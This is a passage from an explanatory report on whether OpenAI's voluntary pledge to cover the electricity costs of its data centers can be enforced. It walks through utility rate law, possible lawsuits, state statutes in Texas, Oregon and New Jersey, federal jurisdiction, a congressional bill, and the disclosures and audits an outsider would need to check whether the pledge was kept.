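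State regulators are increasingly important in deciding where data centers go, according to the business news site PYMNTS (*State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion*, 2026). *Getting It Right Together* (Patel, 2026) reports that Jehmal Hudson, who sits on Virginia's regulatory commission, has been asking who pays, who bears the risk and who decides. Once a commission settles those questions in a tariff, courts will generally hold everyone to it.

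Under the filed rate rule, a utility must charge the rate that its regulator has accepted, and a court won't award damages that would amount to a different rate. In *AT&T v. Central Office Telephone* (1998), a company that resold long-distance calls claimed that AT&T had promised it better service than the filed tariff provided. The US Supreme Court held that the tariff prevailed over the promise. Courts apply the same rule to wholesale electricity, and most state courts apply a version of it to rates that state commissions approve.

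The rule can help or hurt households. If a tariff makes OpenAI pay its full cost, OpenAI can't avoid that cost through a private deal with the utility. But if the tariff charges too little, the utility can't use the Compact to justify a larger bill. The commission would first have to approve a higher rate or a special contract.

The Compact could still be useful at the hearing. A consumer advocate could ask OpenAI's witness to say under oath whether a proposed contract covers the full cost of serving the campus. In Ohio, the data center industry's trade group argued for a minimum bill of 60% instead of 85%. OpenAI would find it awkward to make the same argument after publicly promising to pay the full costs.

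### Could a household sue?

A household could sue, but it would probably lose. It has no contract with OpenAI. It could claim that OpenAI's contract with the utility exists partly for the household's benefit, but courts usually ask whether the two companies meant to let outsiders enforce the contract, and companies commonly write that they did not. If the household sued the utility for overcharging, it would face the filed rate rule, which generally bars lawsuits challenging rates that regulators have approved.

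A household would also have to prove how much the campus had added to its bill. Meeks and colleagues estimated the effect of a data center at about $4 a month, or $48 a year. A class action for 500,000 households could claim $24 million, which might be enough for a law firm to take the case, but the class would face the same legal obstacles as a single household.

A household can instead complain to the commission, or rely on the consumer advocate to represent its interests in a rate case. Even winning mostly helps with future bills, because commissions generally can't change approved rates retroactively. In the earlier example of a utility that had to build a new plant, average pricing cost other customers $136 million a year. If the commission corrected this after three years, those customers would probably not get back the extra $408 million they had already paid.

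California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, once let people sue under its consumer-protection laws even if they had lost nothing themselves. An activist named Marc Kasky did so, suing Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the state's false advertising law covers. The case ended in a $1.5 million settlement. In 2004 California's voters changed the law to require that private plaintiffs have lost money or property. A household suing OpenAI today would have to trace its loss to a false statement, which would be hard because electricity customers generally pay the same rates whether or not they believed OpenAI.

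### Attorneys general, the FTC and investors

A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf over deceptive statements, even without having lost money. But breaking a promise isn't necessarily deception. If OpenAI meant to pay and later ran out of money, its pledge may have been honest at the time.

A false statement of fact would make a stronger case, such as if OpenAI's yearly report stated that a campus had covered its full cost and internal documents showed that OpenAI knew it hadn't. The yearly reports could expose OpenAI to more legal risk than the pledge itself. That risk might encourage honesty or lead OpenAI's lawyers to keep the reports vague.

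Some states' consumer laws also exempt conduct that another agency regulates, which could complicate a case about electricity charges. Many attorneys general can act more directly by representing customers before the utility commission. Michigan's attorney general has challenged DTE's contracts this way.

The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices and has for decades treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company's voluntary promise can therefore lead to a legal duty. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it.

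A promise about power lines is harder to fit into this model, because the FTC has to show that a statement was likely to affect consumers' decisions about a product, and few people choose ChatGPT based on who pays for a substation. Refunds are also hard to win. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has usually had to win an administrative case first and then prove in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Only the FTC can sue under this federal ban.

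OpenAI's planned share sale would add investors to the possible plaintiffs. They could sue if OpenAI misled them about something important to the value of its shares. US law gives companies some protection for honest forecasts, but not for those in an initial public offering, so OpenAI would have to describe the cost of its pledge carefully. But investors would be suing over their own losses and would keep any money they won. They also have a reason to prefer that OpenAI pay less for electricity, so their most plausible complaint would be that it had hidden how expensive the pledge was.

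OpenAI's main company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A data center's neighbors arguably belong to that group, but only stockholders can enforce the duty. To do so, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

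### What can a county enforce?

A county can go to court to enforce a local compact if it signed the compact as a development agreement, granting zoning or permits in exchange. It may also be able to refuse permission for the next building, which is quicker. A compact that OpenAI writes and publishes alone has much the same legal weight as the national pledge.

Tax breaks give a county another way to enforce promises, if the deal lets it recover the money, as the Blueprint proposes. A county could require repayment if the campus opens without posting its financial security. But the penalty may be too small. If the tax break is worth $15 million a year, and the campus saves $136 million a year by paying average instead of incremental cost, losing the tax break wouldn't be enough to make it pay the higher amount.

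A county also can't set the rates of a shareholder-owned utility, so enforcing its own agreement may not help the utility's customers outside the county. In Pike County, Ohio, the Department of Energy might have a similar power over part of the site because, as the landowner, it could write payment requirements into a lease.

### State laws that replace the promise with a duty

The Blueprint asks lawmakers and utility commissions to make developers cover their electricity costs and provide financial assurances. Such rules would also bind OpenAI's partners.

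Texas enacted such a law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more on the ERCOT grid. They must contribute to the cost of connecting them, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and meet standards for financial commitment. They must also tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to drop this one, which should help utilities identify duplicates. Grid operators can cut off power to these customers in an emergency.

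The law covers connection costs better than other grid costs. It requires the state's commission to review how Texas divides transmission costs, but lets it decide what to change. Stricter rules may follow, as Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on new data centers, tighter power rules and an end to their tax breaks, according to Free Press Journal. She would need the legislature's support for much of this.

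Oregon's POWER Act, also from 2025, comes closer to OpenAI's promise of paying the full cost. It requires the state's commission to put data centers above 20 megawatts in their own class, with rates that reflect what they cost to serve. These data centers must sign contracts for at least ten years and pay a minimum amount based on their expected use. The commission still has to choose how to calculate the cost, so the disputes about embedded and incremental cost remain. The law also doesn't cover customers of cooperatives and city-owned utilities, because the commission doesn't set those utilities' rates.

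In the summer of 2026, New Jersey's legislature sent the governor a bill on electricity tariffs for data centers of at least 50 megawatts. It would cover existing data centers as well as new ones (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). That would avoid the gap in Ohio, where developers who signed early escaped the new terms. Owners of existing data centers could reasonably object that the state was changing the price after they had built.

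### The line between state and federal power

State laws can cover only part of the electricity system, because the Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority between the states and the federal government. Broadly, the federal regulator, FERC, oversees wholesale sales and transmission between states, and the states regulate retail sales, local lines and the building of power plants.

The Supreme Court has enforced this division quite strictly. In *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986), it ruled that North Carolina couldn't set retail rates that ignored a federal decision about how two companies should share cheap hydropower. In *Hughes v. Talen* (2016), it struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new power plant a price different from the one PJM's auction produced. Maryland's aim of increasing supply was legitimate, but the program interfered with a wholesale price.

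A state commission can order a utility to charge a data center for its substation. It can usually decide how to divide federally approved transmission charges among the utility's own retail customers, so Ohio could assign data centers a larger share. It can't cancel those charges or shift part of them to another state. It also can't lower PJM's capacity price, but it could probably collect an extra retail charge from a data center and credit the money to other customers in the state.

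Texas is the main exception. Most of its grid has few connections to other states and falls outside FERC's control over rates, so the state can regulate transmission charges and the wholesale market itself. Texas would face fewer legal obstacles than Ohio in passing a law that covered nearly all of a campus's costs.

### The bill in Congress

Congress could change how power is divided between the states and the federal government, but the main bill on data center costs mostly keeps the current division. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce advanced that bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, in July 2026 (Merino, 2026, *Bill to protect households from data center energy costs advances in House*). President Trump expanded his voluntary pledge the same week. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) describes the two as parallel efforts toward the same goal. The full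 House passed the bill in September.

News reports disagree about how strong the bill is. The summary in Scripps News' *Congress moves to shield consumers from AI data center power bills* (2026) describes the bill as "requiring" data centers to cover more infrastructure costs. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) says it forces state regulators to *consider* such requirements, which would let a commission hold a hearing on a rule and then reject it. Congress took much the same approach in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which lists standards that state commissions must consider but may decline to adopt.

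Senate Democrats blocked the bill later in September. They called it little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both houses, after backing curbs on data center construction in the campaign. They may want a stronger bill, but it would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house. The House voted 417 to 3 to ask the states to consider the problem, but two-thirds might not support telling the states what to do. News From The States reports that critics of data centers want Congress to go further but see no obvious next step.

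### What would an outsider need to see?

OpenAI could keep its promise without any law, or break it while every law was satisfied. An outsider who wanted to know which had happened at a campus would need five things:

1. **The utility contract.** It names the customer and sets the length, the minimum bill and the exit fee. It also shows who pays if a new plant goes over budget.
2. **The cost study from the next rate case.** This compares what customers pay with what they cost to serve. The costs and sales should come from the same year.
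3. **The assurance held.** An outsider would need to know its form, and whether the amount covers the utility's unrecovered spending and commitments for the campus.
4. **Metered use.** The yearly total shows how much energy the campus used. The hourly figures show its highest demand, and whether it really cut its use when the grid was short of power.
5. **An independent audit.** The auditor needs access to the utility's costs as well as OpenAI's payments.

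OpenAI's plans cover only part of this list.

| Check | What OpenAI has promised to publish | What utilities disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Nothing reported | AEP Ohio and Dominion publish standard terms, but Georgia Power and DTE keep most of theirs secret |
| Cost study | Nothing reported | Usually public, but by customer class, not by campus |
| Assurance held | Nothing reported beyond the promise to provide it | Often the formula, rarely the amount for one customer |
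| Metered use | Each site's electricity use | Usually confidential for a single customer |
| Independent audit | Yearly in Georgia, no national promise reported | Commission staff can inspect the utility's accounts |

Checking whether OpenAI has covered a site's full costs requires knowing what it pays, as well as the site's demand and the cost of serving it. Suppose a campus has a peak demand of 900 megawatts, and the lines and plants that serve it cost $150 million a year. If the campus pays $10 a month per kilowatt, it contributes $108 million a year, and other customers may have to pay the remaining $42 million. If it pays $16, it contributes about $173 million, which more than covers the cost.

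The cost study may not settle the matter either. If a class contains one campus that pays 80% of its cost and another of the same size that pays 120%, the class as a whole will appear to pay its full cost. In Georgia, the next full rate case also doesn't begin until July 2028.

OpenAI (2026) offered somewhat more in its August letter to Governor Abbott of Texas, promising to work with the state and local communities to provide "accurate and timely information" on electricity use, infrastructure investments, public incentives and community protections. The information on infrastructure investments would fill a gap in the Compact's reporting if it separated what OpenAI paid from what the utility paid. But the letter doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the information.

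OpenAI's promise to avoid nondisclosure agreements covers agreements with public officials, not those with shareholder-owned utilities, which are private companies. OpenAI can therefore sign a confidential power contract with Georgia Power without breaking the Compact. The promise may make more of the contract terms public where a city owns the utility, unless OpenAI relies on the promise's exception for trade secrets.

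A company can show that it paid enough without publishing its price. An auditor could report that a campus's payments came to 104% of the incremental cost of serving it, using a method the commission had approved. That number would give households most of what they need to know and reveal little to a rival developer. The utility could also report that it had $400 million of unrecovered spending on a campus and held $300 million in security, which would show a $100 million gap without revealing any rate.

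The type of audit also matters. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant settle on a list of checks, and the accountant reports the results without giving an overall opinion. OpenAI could pass every check on a list that left out transmission costs. In a full examination, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's claim is correct, so the claim has to be specific enough to test.

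### Why bother with a voluntary promise?

The best argument for a voluntary promise is that it can take effect quickly. Wisconsin's commission took more than a year to decide on We Energies' tariff, whereas OpenAI could start applying its Compact to negotiations on the day of publication. A developer that intends to build within two years may sign its power contract before a slow legislature has held a hearing.

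The Compact can also apply where the law doesn't. It covers campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, even in states without a large-load tariff or where a cooperative or city-owned utility sets its own rates. SEPA counted 13 states that had no such tariff even under consideration in June 2026.

Strict rules might also drive some data centers off the grid altogether, where utility tariffs wouldn't apply to them. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas with no grid connection, according to a report cited in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). Microsoft is developing another such site with Chevron, of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away.

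The Energy Mag noted that OpenAI's January pledge closely mirrored one Microsoft had made a week earlier. Anthropic and Google later made similar pledges. Once several companies have promised to pay these costs, a legislator can ask why a law requiring them to do so would be a burden.

Critics reply that OpenAI decides what its promise means and whether it has kept it, and OpenAI's record supports them. In January it made a promise about other people's electricity prices, and in the Compact it changed this to a promise about its own payments without needing anyone's approval. A utility making the same change to a tariff would have had to file it with the commission and explain it to the other parties.

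A pledge can also weaken the case for a law if legislators conclude that companies have already solved the problem. OpenAI has partly answered this criticism by asking for binding rules, although helping to write those rules would give it more influence over the details.

Pomerantz, a critic of utilities, wants governments to offer data centers faster grid connections in exchange for operating and paying for power in ways that benefit all customers. He expects shareholder-owned utilities to fight this at least as hard as developers do, because it would threaten their profits. If he is right, OpenAI's support for stricter rules won't be enough to get them passed, and the company could end up arguing against the utilities it depends on for power.
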